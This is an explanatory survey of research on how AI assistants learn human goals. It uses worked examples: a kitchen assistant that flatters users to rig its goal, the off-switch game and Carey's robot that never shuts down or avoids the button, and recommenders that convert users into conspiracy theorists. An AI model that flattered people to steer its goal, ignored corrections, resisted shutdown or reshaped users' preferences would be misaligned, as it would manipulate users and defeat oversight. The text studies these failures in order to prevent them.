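The other way to make learning uninfluenceable is to ask what the agent would have learned if it had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If the agent's instruction is to follow the goal that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence the goal. If the instruction is to follow the goal that the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself. If the instruction is to follow the goal that the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can't influence the goal. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message isn't evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

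The general method needs a default policy, a fixed way of behaving that nobody optimizes. For each candidate environment, the agent works out what history the default policy would produce and which goal the learning process would draw from that history. That goal is then a fact about the environment. The comparison agent in the grid experiments used this method, with "walk to the mother" as its default policy.

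In the two-plan example, the natural default is to ask plainly. The assistant's goal is then to carry out whichever plan the user would have named if asked plainly, which is A with probability 0.55. If the assistant flatters the user, the reply gives it no information about which plan that is, so it carries out A and expects 0.55 × 10 = 5.5. If it asks plainly, it expects 8.2.

Armstrong and colleagues also give a purely algebraic repair. Whenever an action would shift the average goal, the method adds a correction that shifts it back. With plain asking as the default, flattery raises the weight on A from 0.55 to 0.95, so the method takes 0.4 off A and adds 0.4 to B. After a flattered thumbs-up, the goal is 0.6 of A plus 0.4 of B, and carrying out plan A pays only 6. After a flattered thumbs-down, it is 1.4 of B minus 0.4 of A, and plan B pays 8.4. The assistant's own estimates under each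 design are:

| How the assistant learns its goal | Flatter | Ask plainly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 9.8 | 8.2 |
| Fixed rule with the algebraic correction | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Counterfactual, with plain asking as the default | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Bayesian, with an accurate human model | 5.0 | 6.9 |

Only the assistant with the uncorrected fixed rule flatters. The Bayesian estimate for asking plainly is lower than the others because it allows for the 20% of users wanting B who give a thumbs-up anyway. The other designs take the answer to a plain question at face value. The algebraic correction produces goals that nobody proposed, such as one that counts plan A as a harm, so it may behave oddly in settings more complex than a choice between two kitchens.

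Everitt and colleagues represent counterfactual learning with two linked copies of the diagram, one for what really happens and one for what would have happened under the default policy. The reward depends on the real state of the world and the hypothetical goal. The agent's only reason to influence its real, implemented reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one. This conclusion needs roughly the same three assumptions as their earlier argument about ratings, applied to the reward function.

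Unlike direct learning, this approach doesn't require anyone to specify how feedback relates to θ. The agent can learn from experience how the user responds and use that to predict the response to the default policy. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, suppose the default policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have ended with a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

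The method needs the causes of the user's behaviour to be stable, learnable and the same in the real and hypothetical worlds. It also needs a default policy that has little effect on the user. Someone has to judge which policies qualify, which in the kitchen example means deciding what counts as a plain question. Both methods take substantial computation.

The agent may also ignore real corrections. Suppose the assistant starts on plan A, discovers that the plan requires removing a load-bearing wall, and tells the user, who switches to plan B. Under the default policy, nobody would have looked at the wall and the user would not have objected. The assistant's goal is still set by the user's answer to the original question, so it has no reason to take the correction into account.

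An uninfluenceable goal can still be a bad one. Suppose an agent's goal is set by a message that someone wrote an hour ago, and the message is "get as many thumbs-ups as possible". The agent can't influence that goal, but it will flatter people to achieve it.

### Goals that people can still change

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions conflict with developers' usual wish to modify the learning process while the system is running. A process that people can modify in this way will almost certainly be riggable, because the system's behaviour affects which modifications they make. Designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance. In the child's case, they would have to define "parent" and "asking" precisely enough that, for instance, bribing the mother beforehand doesn't count. The grid experiments avoid this problem because the agent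 asks by stepping onto a square. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromise processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify.

Everitt and colleagues propose a design that would leave people some control. The agent learns about its goal by one of the uninfluenceable methods but plans as though the learning process will never change, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a change. If the learning starts to go wrong, the user can replace it with a process that always returns the current reward function, and from then on correct the goal by hand.

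The drawback is that the agent plans as though its reward function will stay the same, so it doesn't prepare for changes. It can spend several turns pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, spend more turns pushing them out to make room for diamonds.

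## What if the assistant's model of the person is wrong?

An assistant that cannot steer its learning can still learn the wrong thing, because it interprets feedback using a model of the person that somebody had to supply and may have gotten wrong. The two-plan example shows how much damage one mistake in that model can do.

Suppose the assistant's model of the person is right about plain questions but wrongly assumes that flattery doesn't affect ratings. The assistant expects to choose the right kitchen plan 85% of the time whether or not it flatters, so it has no reason to flatter. If it flatters anyway, it gets a thumbs-up 95% of the time, and each thumbs-up raises its confidence that plan A is right from 50% to 82%. It then carries out plan A for nearly everyone and is right half the time.

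More feedback of the same kind makes the error worse. If flattery leads the same user to give a second thumbs-up, the assistant's belief in A rises to 95%, and a third raises it to 99%, but the assistant's real chance of being right is still 50%.

The assistant with a fixed update rule ("When can a system steer what it learns about its own goal?") flattered on purpose. An assistant with a wrong model of the person expects to gain nothing from flattery, and better predictions would correct its mistake. A developer who looks only for incentives to manipulate will therefore not find this problem.

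An assistant with no reason to flatter may also have no reason to avoid it. Here it is exactly indifferent, so any small consideration can decide whether it flatters. If it thinks users enjoy a compliment, and that the enjoyment is worth 0.01 on a scale where the right kitchen is worth 1, it will always flatter. It expects a value of 0.86 from doing so but gets 0.51.

The model predicts that flattery will get a thumbs-up 55% of the time, and the actual rate is 95%. A developer who compares the two numbers can see that the model is wrong, but the ratings alone do not show how to correct it.

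### Wants and mistakes look alike

The obvious remedy is to let the assistant learn how people behave at the same time as it learns what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, meaning a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, with all the person's biases built in. They then suppose that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Many pairs fit that behaviour equally well:

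- The person has ordinary wants and pursues them fairly well, with some familiar biases.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- The person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and is consistently terrible at getting it.

Watching the person in more situations does not help, because all four descriptions predict the same behaviour everywhere. Without further assumptions, the assistant can't protect itself by acting cautiously either. Whatever policy it follows, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

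Machine-learning researchers often escape such results by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Every pair has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and a few extra lines of code turn that behaviour into "wants to do exactly what they do". A sensible pair also has to specify the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Turning a sensible pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the useless explanations and does not distinguish a person's wants from their opposites.

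The claim that sensible descriptions must be complicated is the weakest part of this, since Armstrong and Mindermann support it with qualitative arguments and call it a conjecture. The result about opposites does not depend on that claim.

The kitchen ratings have the same ambiguity. Perhaps half of users want A, and flattery makes nearly everyone approve. Or perhaps 95% of users want A, but many of them misreport when asked plainly, and flattery makes them comfortable admitting it. Both explanations predict 55% approval with plain questions and 95% with flattery.

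Most people would pick the first story immediately because they share assumptions about what flattery does. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They concern what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake, and no amount of observation can supply them. The researchers hope that a few such assumptions plus plenty of data will be enough, but someone has to choose the assumptions.

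### How accurate does the model have to be?

Researchers usually assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. It is the rule from the train example, and RLHF uses it to interpret comparisons. It allows only for random mistakes, but real mistakes are often systematic. People overvalue the near future, for instance, or overestimate their control over chance events.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compared an observer who knew what kind of irrationality a person had with one who always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption harmed the observer's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward at the bottom of a grid because they can't see the better one at the top. The observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the bottom reward must be nearly as good.

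No model of people will be exact, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. The paper measures the model's error by how far its predicted probabilities are from the person's real ones.

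The discouraging theorem assumes that actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, who would be most likely to produce exactly that data, and whose true θ is very far from the inferred one. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the actions in the data, and nobody expects real people to behave this way. For example, a person might be a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action inside one tiny interval, but only if θ is below 0.001. If the interval is narrow enough, the model still looks almost perfect. But one action inside it is overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001, and an observer using the standard model will miss this.

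The encouraging theorem rules out such people. It assumes, roughly, that when raising a reward has made some action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive again. Then:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The constant c is larger when the person's choices respond more sharply to θ. Improving the human model then lowers the upper bound on the error in what the assistant learns. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks the assumption, but the relationship held for simulated people who misjudged how the world works, were short-sighted, or were still learning the task. They also had 10 people play the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. As Hong and colleagues moved their human model from perfect play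 towards the imitation, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad shrank steadily.

This is good evidence that an ordinary, slightly wrong model is usable, but it is less reassuring about flattery. For users who want B, the assistant predicts a thumbs-up 20% of the time and gets one 95% of the time, which is a large error. The theorem also averages the model's errors over the situations the person actually meets, so a model that is right about plain questions has no average error until the assistant starts to flatter.

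Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would determine θ if the model were right, and they measure errors in θ itself. They warn that in some environments a small error in θ leads to very bad behaviour.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Noisy rationality also assumes that people already know what they want. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when a helper wrongly assumes this.

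In their experiments, a simulated person has 50 turns to choose among four options, each paying 1 with its own unknown probability. On each turn, the person asks for an option, but the helper decides which one they get. Only the person sees the payoff, so the helper has to learn from the requests. The researchers trained one helper for each way the person might learn, and another on the assumption that the person already knew the best option and only occasionally asked for another by mistake.

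| How the person chooses | Gain from a helper with the right model | Gain from a helper that assumes they already know |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the option with the best record so far | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a choice that paid, otherwise switches at random | 3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | 0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well, with some noise | 2.43 | 1.28 |
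| Learns almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The gains are changes in total reward compared with no help. Help based on the wrong assumption was worse than none in four of the five cases. Help based on the right model also slightly hurt the near-perfect learner, which the researchers attribute to their approximate training method.

The harm comes from locking in early choices. Suppose someone has a usual restaurant and tries a new one when it is having a bad night. They go back to the usual place, and a helper that assumes they know their own taste keeps booking it, so they may never find out that the new restaurant is better. In a variant, the helper could either act or let the person act. The helper that accounted for the person still learning their taste first tried the options for them, then watched what they chose, then settled on the best, while the other helper never explored.

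The wrong assumption also made the helper overconfident. In a separate test with five choices per person, an observer that assumed the person already knew the answer ended up with a worse estimate of the payoffs than its starting guess for three of the five kinds of learner.

The easiest person to help was a poor learner who repeated a choice if it was rewarded and otherwise switched, so each request revealed whether the previous choice had been rewarded. With help, this person did almost as well as the near-perfect learner did alone. All of these people were simulated and followed simple rules, so the results show that the mistake can substantially reduce performance, but not by how much it would do so with real users.

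### Will it still accept a correction?

In the cases so far, the assistant has misread what a person wants. A person who notices the mistake can usually correct it, and in the train example the assistant had no reason to resist. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines how far the assistant's willingness to accept correction depends on its opinion of the person.

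The assistant can take an action straight away, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. Suppose the assistant thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which value is correct, and being switched off is worth 0.

| What the assistant does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts straight away | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
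| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Waits for a person who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Waits for a person who errs with probability e | 6 − 10e |

A person who never errs stops the action only when it is bad, so waiting for their decision keeps the gains and removes the losses. This is Good's theorem about free evidence again. A person who errs with probability e allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so the expected value of waiting is 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the general formula for any beliefs and any error rates.

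Waiting beats acting only while e is below 0.4, the assistant's own chance of being wrong. The two match because the possible gain and loss are the same size. Whenever that is true, the assistant prefers waiting to acting only if it thinks the person is less likely to make a mistake than it is.

The assistant has to see the person's decision as evidence for this to work. If a power cut switched it off at random 40% of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and it would do better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general rule for an assistant whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

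incentive to wait = σ² × (how strongly the person's choice responds to the action's value) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the assistant)

The assistant has more reason to wait for the person's decision when it is uncertain about the action, or when the person's decisions track the action's value. It has more reason to go ahead when it is confident and the person often overrules it. For example, a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car should not get an off switch.

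The assistant can only use its estimate of the person's reliability, and that estimate is part of the human model. Suppose the person in the table really errs 5% of the time, but the assistant estimates 45%. It then acts instead of waiting, so it earns 2 on average rather than 5.5.

Making the assistant as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an assistant with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies waits more readily but is less useful, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from.

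### When the assistant has nothing left to learn

The more the assistant learns about the person, the less reason it has to wait. If it becomes 99% sure that the action is good, it will wait only for someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the assistant is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. Once the assistant has learned everything it can from the person's behaviour, it treats any further objection as a mistake. Some alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

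If the assistant is justifiably certain about what a person wants, it may be right not to defer to them, just as a self-driving car should not obey a toddler. Even then, the person may know something about the world that the assistant doesn't, so it can still have a reason to listen.

A wrong model of the person can make the assistant more certain than it should be. In the kitchen example, three thumbs-ups won by flattery made the assistant 99% sure of plan A. If the stakes are equal and it thinks the user errs 5% of the time, it will start work on plan A without waiting for approval. It will be right only half the time, compared with 95% if the user had decided.

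The theory also assumes that the assistant can learn about the action only from the person with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an assistant with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and three colleagues including Russell, considers a person who knows θ and gives a robot an order at every step, but sometimes gives a bad one. The robot learns from the orders and can disobey them. A blindly obedient robot carries out every mistaken order. According to the paper's first theorem, a robot with correct beliefs about θ does at least as well on average as the obedient one if it disobeys whenever its beliefs favour a different action. The theorem doesn't guarantee this if the robot's beliefs are wrong.

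The same paper proposes a safeguard in which the robot follows orders for a fixed number of steps while it checks how well its model predicts them. If the model predicts them well, the robot starts acting on its own judgement; otherwise it keeps obeying. This would catch the kitchen assistant if it flattered during the trial, because it would get far more thumbs-ups than its model predicted. But the check would miss the problem if the assistant asked plainly during the trial and began to flatter afterwards.

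*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes another way to pass the check. The robot's model treats two different actions as one, so it "predicts" every order perfectly, but the robot always carries out the worse of the two. If the better action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

Carey's main counterexample is a game with a cautious option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, with both values of θ equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the assistant believe that the risky option is worth +54 when θ is 1. The faulty assistant prefers the risky option whatever θ is. It learns nothing about θ from an order to take the cautious option, because it expects the opposite order equally strongly under either value. It dismisses the order as a slip, even though it assumes that the person slips less than 1% of the time.

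The assistant is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of cases, and those cases cost 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 on average. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the game loses value whatever the person does. Carey then adds a shutdown button and varies how the assistant responds to it:

| Design | Best average result the person can get |
|---|---|
| The assistant decides whether to obey the button | Below 0 |
| Its code forces it to obey the button | 0.9 |
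| Its code forces it to obey, but it can avoid the place where the button works | Below 0 |
| It gets a large reward for shutting down | 0 |

In the second design, the person orders the cautious option and presses the button if the assistant chooses the risky one. A working assistant earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9. In the last design, even a working assistant shuts itself down. Carey also tried giving the assistant a reward exactly equal to what it would lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the button leaves the assistant worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit.

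Carey chose the sizes of the fault and the loss, and a loss of 10 would have averaged only 0.5. The example shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it would be. It is still a problem for the off-switch result, because a shutdown button is for cases where something has already gone wrong, and in some of those cases the assistant no longer has a reason to obey it. Carey's alternative is a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is faulty and that the assistant has no reason to remove.

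### Richer priors

One reply is to give the assistant more candidate models of the person. Suppose the kitchen assistant gives a 90% probability to its old model and 10% to one in which flattery gets a thumbs-up from 95% of people, whatever they prefer. It now expects to be right 81.5% of the time if it flatters (0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 50%), compared with 85% if it asks plainly. It was indifferent between the two before, but now has a reason to ask plainly. The assistant does not need to be sure that flattery distorts ratings, but it needs a candidate model in which flattery does.

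De Peuter and Kaski tested an assistant that infers a person's biases and preferences together. In one experiment, it helped simulated tourists choose from 100 places to visit. About half of the tourists had an anchoring bias and refused to consider any place more than 500 metres from their current route. After 11 interactions, the assistant that worked out who had the bias did better than versions that assumed everyone had it or that nobody did. In a second experiment, simulated managers decided how much stock to produce while misjudging demand. They earned an average of 124 alone and 186 with advice. A fully automated system that knew the true reward function earned 188.

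Because the person can reject advice, the damage from a bad model is limited, unless their biases lead them to follow a bad suggestion. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when the model of the person is wrong, and they doubt that anyone could build a perfect one. However, their set of candidate reward functions did not include the true one, and late in the tourist experiment the methods had high error despite low uncertainty. They also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit them.

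The list of possible biases is itself a normative assumption. An assistant can detect anchoring if it is on the list, but someone first had to decide that ignoring distant places, for example, reflects a bias rather than a dislike of walking.

### Anchor signals

Another reply is to find at least one signal that people trust, called an anchor signal. This is a behaviour that the designer is willing to assume is connected to what a person wants in a particular way, and the designer can use it to judge how informative the other signals are.

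For example, the kitchen company could assume that anyone who pays a deposit on plan B with their own money wants B, then look at how those people had rated plan A. If 20% of those the assistant asked plainly gave plan A a thumbs-up, and 95% of those it flattered did, the company has learned how flattery affects ratings without assuming it in advance.

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) developed this approach for recommendation systems, which mostly predict whether a user will click. The researchers treat an item's value to a user as a hidden variable and estimate it from the user's behaviour. They applied the method to millions of Twitter users and judged the results qualitatively. Designers who use the framework must also state what they value, which makes the normative assumption explicit.

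An anchor works only if the assistant can't influence it. If flattery also dissuaded some users from paying a deposit on B, the flattered users who still paid would be unusually resistant to flattery, and their ratings would make its effect look smaller than it is.

### Helping without inferring rewards

One radical response is to stop guessing what people want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, which means how much their actions affect what happens next. Empowerment is measured as mutual information, or how much knowing the person's current action helps predict the future. An assistant could increase it by moving an obstacle out of someone's path.

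Empowerment provably gives a lower bound on a person's average reward if people's goals are spread evenly over every possible state, every state is reachable, and the assistant looks far enough ahead. The training method needs no model of the person's reward, but the proof still assumes that the person is noisily rational.

They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, with a program trained to imitate human players in place of a person:

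| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferring the reward | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, the assistant that inferred the reward did much worse than one that moved at random. The researchers have not tested their method with real people, and it requires the assistant to see the person's actions.

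Empowerment would also discourage flattery in the two-plan example. If the assistant carries out A after a thumbs-up and B after a thumbs-down, the user's influence depends on how unpredictable the rating is. A plain question that gets a thumbs-up 55% of the time gives the user 0.99 bits of influence, while a flattering one that gets a thumbs-up 95% of the time gives 0.29 bits. But a question so confusing that users answer at random gives a full bit, even though the assistant would then choose the right plan only half the time. Empowerment measures whether the person's choices have effects, even if the person doesn't want those effects.

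Protecting a person's options can also conflict directly with what they want, as the researchers acknowledge. A couple who have a child have fewer options for where to go on holiday, so an assistant that protected their options might try to stop them from having one.

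## What if the assistant can change what the person wants?

So far, the user's wants have stayed the same. The assistant might misread them or influence what it learned about them, but a user who wanted plan B at the start still wanted plan B at the end. But real people's wants change, and an assistant that talks to someone every day can influence how they change.

Suppose the kitchen assistant knows for certain that its user wants plan B. As before, plan A is worth 10 to a user who wants A, plan B is worth 6 to a user who wants B, and the wrong plan is worth nothing. The assistant also knows that showing this user well-chosen photographs for a week would make them sincerely want A. Carrying out B is worth 6. Showing the photographs and then carrying out A is worth 10 by the user's new preferences and 0 by their original ones.

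The assistant's beliefs about the user are correct all week, so it hasn't rigged its learning ("When can a system steer what it learns about its own goal?"). Its model of the user is also accurate, or it couldn't know that the photographs will work. But the standard assistance game draws one θ at the start and keeps it, so the definition doesn't determine whether the return is 10 or 0.

In the repeated version of the game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, θ can differ from round to round, but nature fixes the whole sequence before the first round, so the assistant can't influence it. They also prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally when each new θ can depend on earlier rounds.

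### Rewards that can move

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) replaces the fixed reward function with one that can change, in a model called a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). The model keeps the states, reward parameters θ and reward functions of an assistance game, but only the AI system acts. The main change is that the transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability of the next θ as well as the next state.

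An action can therefore change the person as well as the world. The system observes θ and knows how its actions affect θ. This assumption is unrealistic, but it separates the problem of changing what people want from the problem of not knowing what they want.

In this model, θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning method would infer if run on that person now. They doubt that turning down a second breakfast should count as a change in someone's reward function, but they think it will be very hard to separate such effects from preferences. A person who is still finding out what they like ("What if the assistant's model of the person is wrong?") would also look like a person whose θ is changing.

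To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has a "do nothing" action and ask how θ would evolve if it always took that action. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the paths θ might take, compared with always doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

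This definition includes side effects. A system rewarded only for behaving as randomly as possible gains nothing by changing anyone, but if its random behaviour happens to change people, its objective still counts as one that leads to influence. The causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues would show no incentive here, because they show one only when the system gains from the change itself.

A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under every θ that the person could reach. If one policy is optimal under all of them, the designer can use it without deciding which θ to optimize for.

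### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the paper's main example, an app can either show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If the app then does nothing, he returns to his old self.

| | Do nothing | Show the videos |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Bob's preferences as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob wants the app never to show him the videos, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while the changed Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stopped being one. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

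A recommender system trained to maximize clicks over time scores each step by the clicks it gets at that step, so the judge is whoever Bob has become by then. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Its total depends on how many steps the system plans for:

| Steps | Do nothing throughout | Show the videos throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

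The first video earns 110 less reward than doing nothing, and every later one earns 90 more. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore earns more by influencing Bob, although he strongly objected to this at first.

Even if the numbers are right, concluding that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist requires two assumptions that philosophers and economists dispute. One is that a person's welfare is the sum of their rewards over time. The other is that points awarded by the original Bob and the changed Bob measure the same thing.

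Another reply is that the original Bob should have given the videos a much lower score. If he had known the app was planning ten steps ahead, he could have rated them −1,000 so that they weren't worth showing. But the changed Bob could then raise his own rating from 100 to 200, making the videos worth showing again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the two Bobs would never stop revising their scores.

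They also prove a general result about real-time reward for problems with two possible versions of the person, no element of chance, and a change that can't be undone. A system that plans far enough ahead will always change the person if the best average reward per step after the change, as the changed person judges it, is higher by any margin than the best average without the change, as the original person judges it.

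Changing someone causes a one-time loss, followed by a gain at every later step. If the loss is 500 and the gain is 1 per step, the gains make up for the loss after 500 steps. Bob's case is not strictly an instance of the theorem, because he can change back, but the arithmetic is the same. The theorem requires only that one version of the person be easier to please than the other, which must be true of most people.

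### The reluctant poet

An obvious fix is to judge every step by the person's initial preferences, an approach Carroll and colleagues call initial reward. A system that does this gains nothing by making Bob love conspiracy videos, so it doesn't steer him toward them.

But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will keep showing him the videos. If he later saw through them, the system would convert him back, ignoring what he now wants. Learning his preferences again every few months might not help, because each time he would ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their other example is a therapy chatbot that learns its user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy habits of thought, and then encourages those habits even though he would have come to question them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*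 (2026) makes a similar point about personalized assistants that aim to satisfy a user's inferred preferences and become misaligned as circumstances change.

Judging by a person's initial preferences can also cause the preference change it was meant to prevent. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though he doesn't expect it to make him happy. He won't pursue it without encouragement, and if he does become a poet, he will hate it and rate every step at −10. A system that serves his initial preferences will encourage him to become a poet, which changes what he wants, and will keep encouraging him even after he comes to hate it.

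The change in what Derek wants is a side effect of reaching the outcome he first asked for, and the system gains nothing from it. Designs that only remove the incentive to alter the reward function therefore do not rule it out. There is also no limit on how unhappy Derek can become, because his later ratings do not count. If he rated each step at −1,000 instead of −10, the system would behave in exactly the same way.

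Carroll and colleagues adapted the example of Derek from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. The puzzle is whether a wish still has any authority over someone who no longer has it. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If only the latest wish counts, nobody can rely on an assistant to help them keep a resolution.

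### Planning less far ahead

The Bob example suggests a different fix, making the system plan fewer steps ahead. With a horizon of one or two steps, the app leaves him alone. A system trained with a short horizon also cannot learn kinds of influence that take many steps, including useful ones such as teaching someone a difficult idea.

Clickbait shows why this repair is only partial. Suppose a trusting reader gets 5 from a good article and 8 from clickbait. One piece of clickbait permanently destroys that trust, after which the reader gets 2 from a good article and 0 from clickbait. (These numbers are invented.)

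A system that plans one article ahead compares 8 with 5 and serves the clickbait. It then serves good articles to a reader who no longer trusts them, and the total over ten articles is 8 + 9 × 2 = 26. A system that plans all ten serves nine good articles and then one piece of clickbait, for a total of 9 × 5 + 8 = 53. The longer horizon lets it take the loss of trust into account, but it still ends with clickbait because there are no later articles for that loss to affect. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

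A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them more time to produce benefits, but it also includes the delayed drawbacks of some kinds. As the horizon grows, the same kind of influence can go from impossible to possible but not worthwhile, then become worthwhile, and later stop being worthwhile. Someone choosing a horizon would need to know which kinds of influence are available in that setting and when their drawbacks appear.

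### Eight answers to whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, which differ in whose preferences they use to judge the system's behaviour.

| Objective | Whose preferences judge each step | What it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Satisfying people as they are at each moment | Favours turning people into ones who are easier to please |
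| Final | The person's at the end | Approval in hindsight | Favours winning people over by any means |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Carrying out the original wishes | Locks in old preferences, and can still change people |
| Natural drift | Those the person would have had by then without the system | Serving people as they would have developed anyway | Gives up on helping them develop further, and can still change them |
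| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, with all influence forbidden | Satisfying people without altering how they develop | Often leaves the system doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person's now, with no planning ahead | Pleasing people immediately | Can still influence them, and is less capable |
| Privileged | One set of preferences that the designer selects | Serving what the designer considers the person's true wishes | Somebody has to select it, and serving it can still move people away from it |
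| Unanimous improvement | All those the person could come to have | Changes that no version of the person would regret | Often allows only doing nothing |

A designer might choose, as the privileged objective, the preferences someone would have if they knew more and thought faster. Unanimous improvement (which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD) permits only policies that every reachable θ rates at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those, the chosen policy must be one that can't be made better for one θ without becoming worse for another.

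The paper works out what the best policy would be in each example. These are the results when Bob starts as his original self, the system plans at least three steps ahead for him, and the reader starts out trusting:

| Objective | Bob | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Good articles, then clickbait at the end |
| Final | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step | Good articles |
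| Initial | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Natural drift | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Good articles |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait, until trust is gone |
| Unanimous improvement | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Good articles |

The privileged objective isn't in this table because its behaviour depends on which preferences the designer selects. If the designer selects the ones the person started with, it behaves like the initial objective.

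A system optimizing the final objective converts Bob even if it plans only one step, because Bob judges the result after he has been converted. More oddly, it encourages Derek at every step except the last, apparently so that he will give up poetry, recover his old ambition, and look back on his years as a poet with approval.

Carroll and colleagues consider the usual form of RLHF similar to the final objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their opinions. They suggest that this can help explain flattery and deception by trained models.

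Similar incentives appear in a harmless setting, the cooking game Overcooked. A person and a robot play together, and the person gets a little extra reward for doing the job they prefer, either carrying onions to the pots or carrying plates for finished soups. Doing a job makes the person like it more. Each dish needs three onions and one plate, so someone who prefers onions can earn up to 2 more points per dish than someone who prefers plates. Under real-time reward, a robot helping a person who prefers plates has a reason to block the way to the plates until the person switches to onions and comes to prefer them. Under initial reward, it has a reason to stop the person from ever picking up an onion, in case they come to enjoy it.

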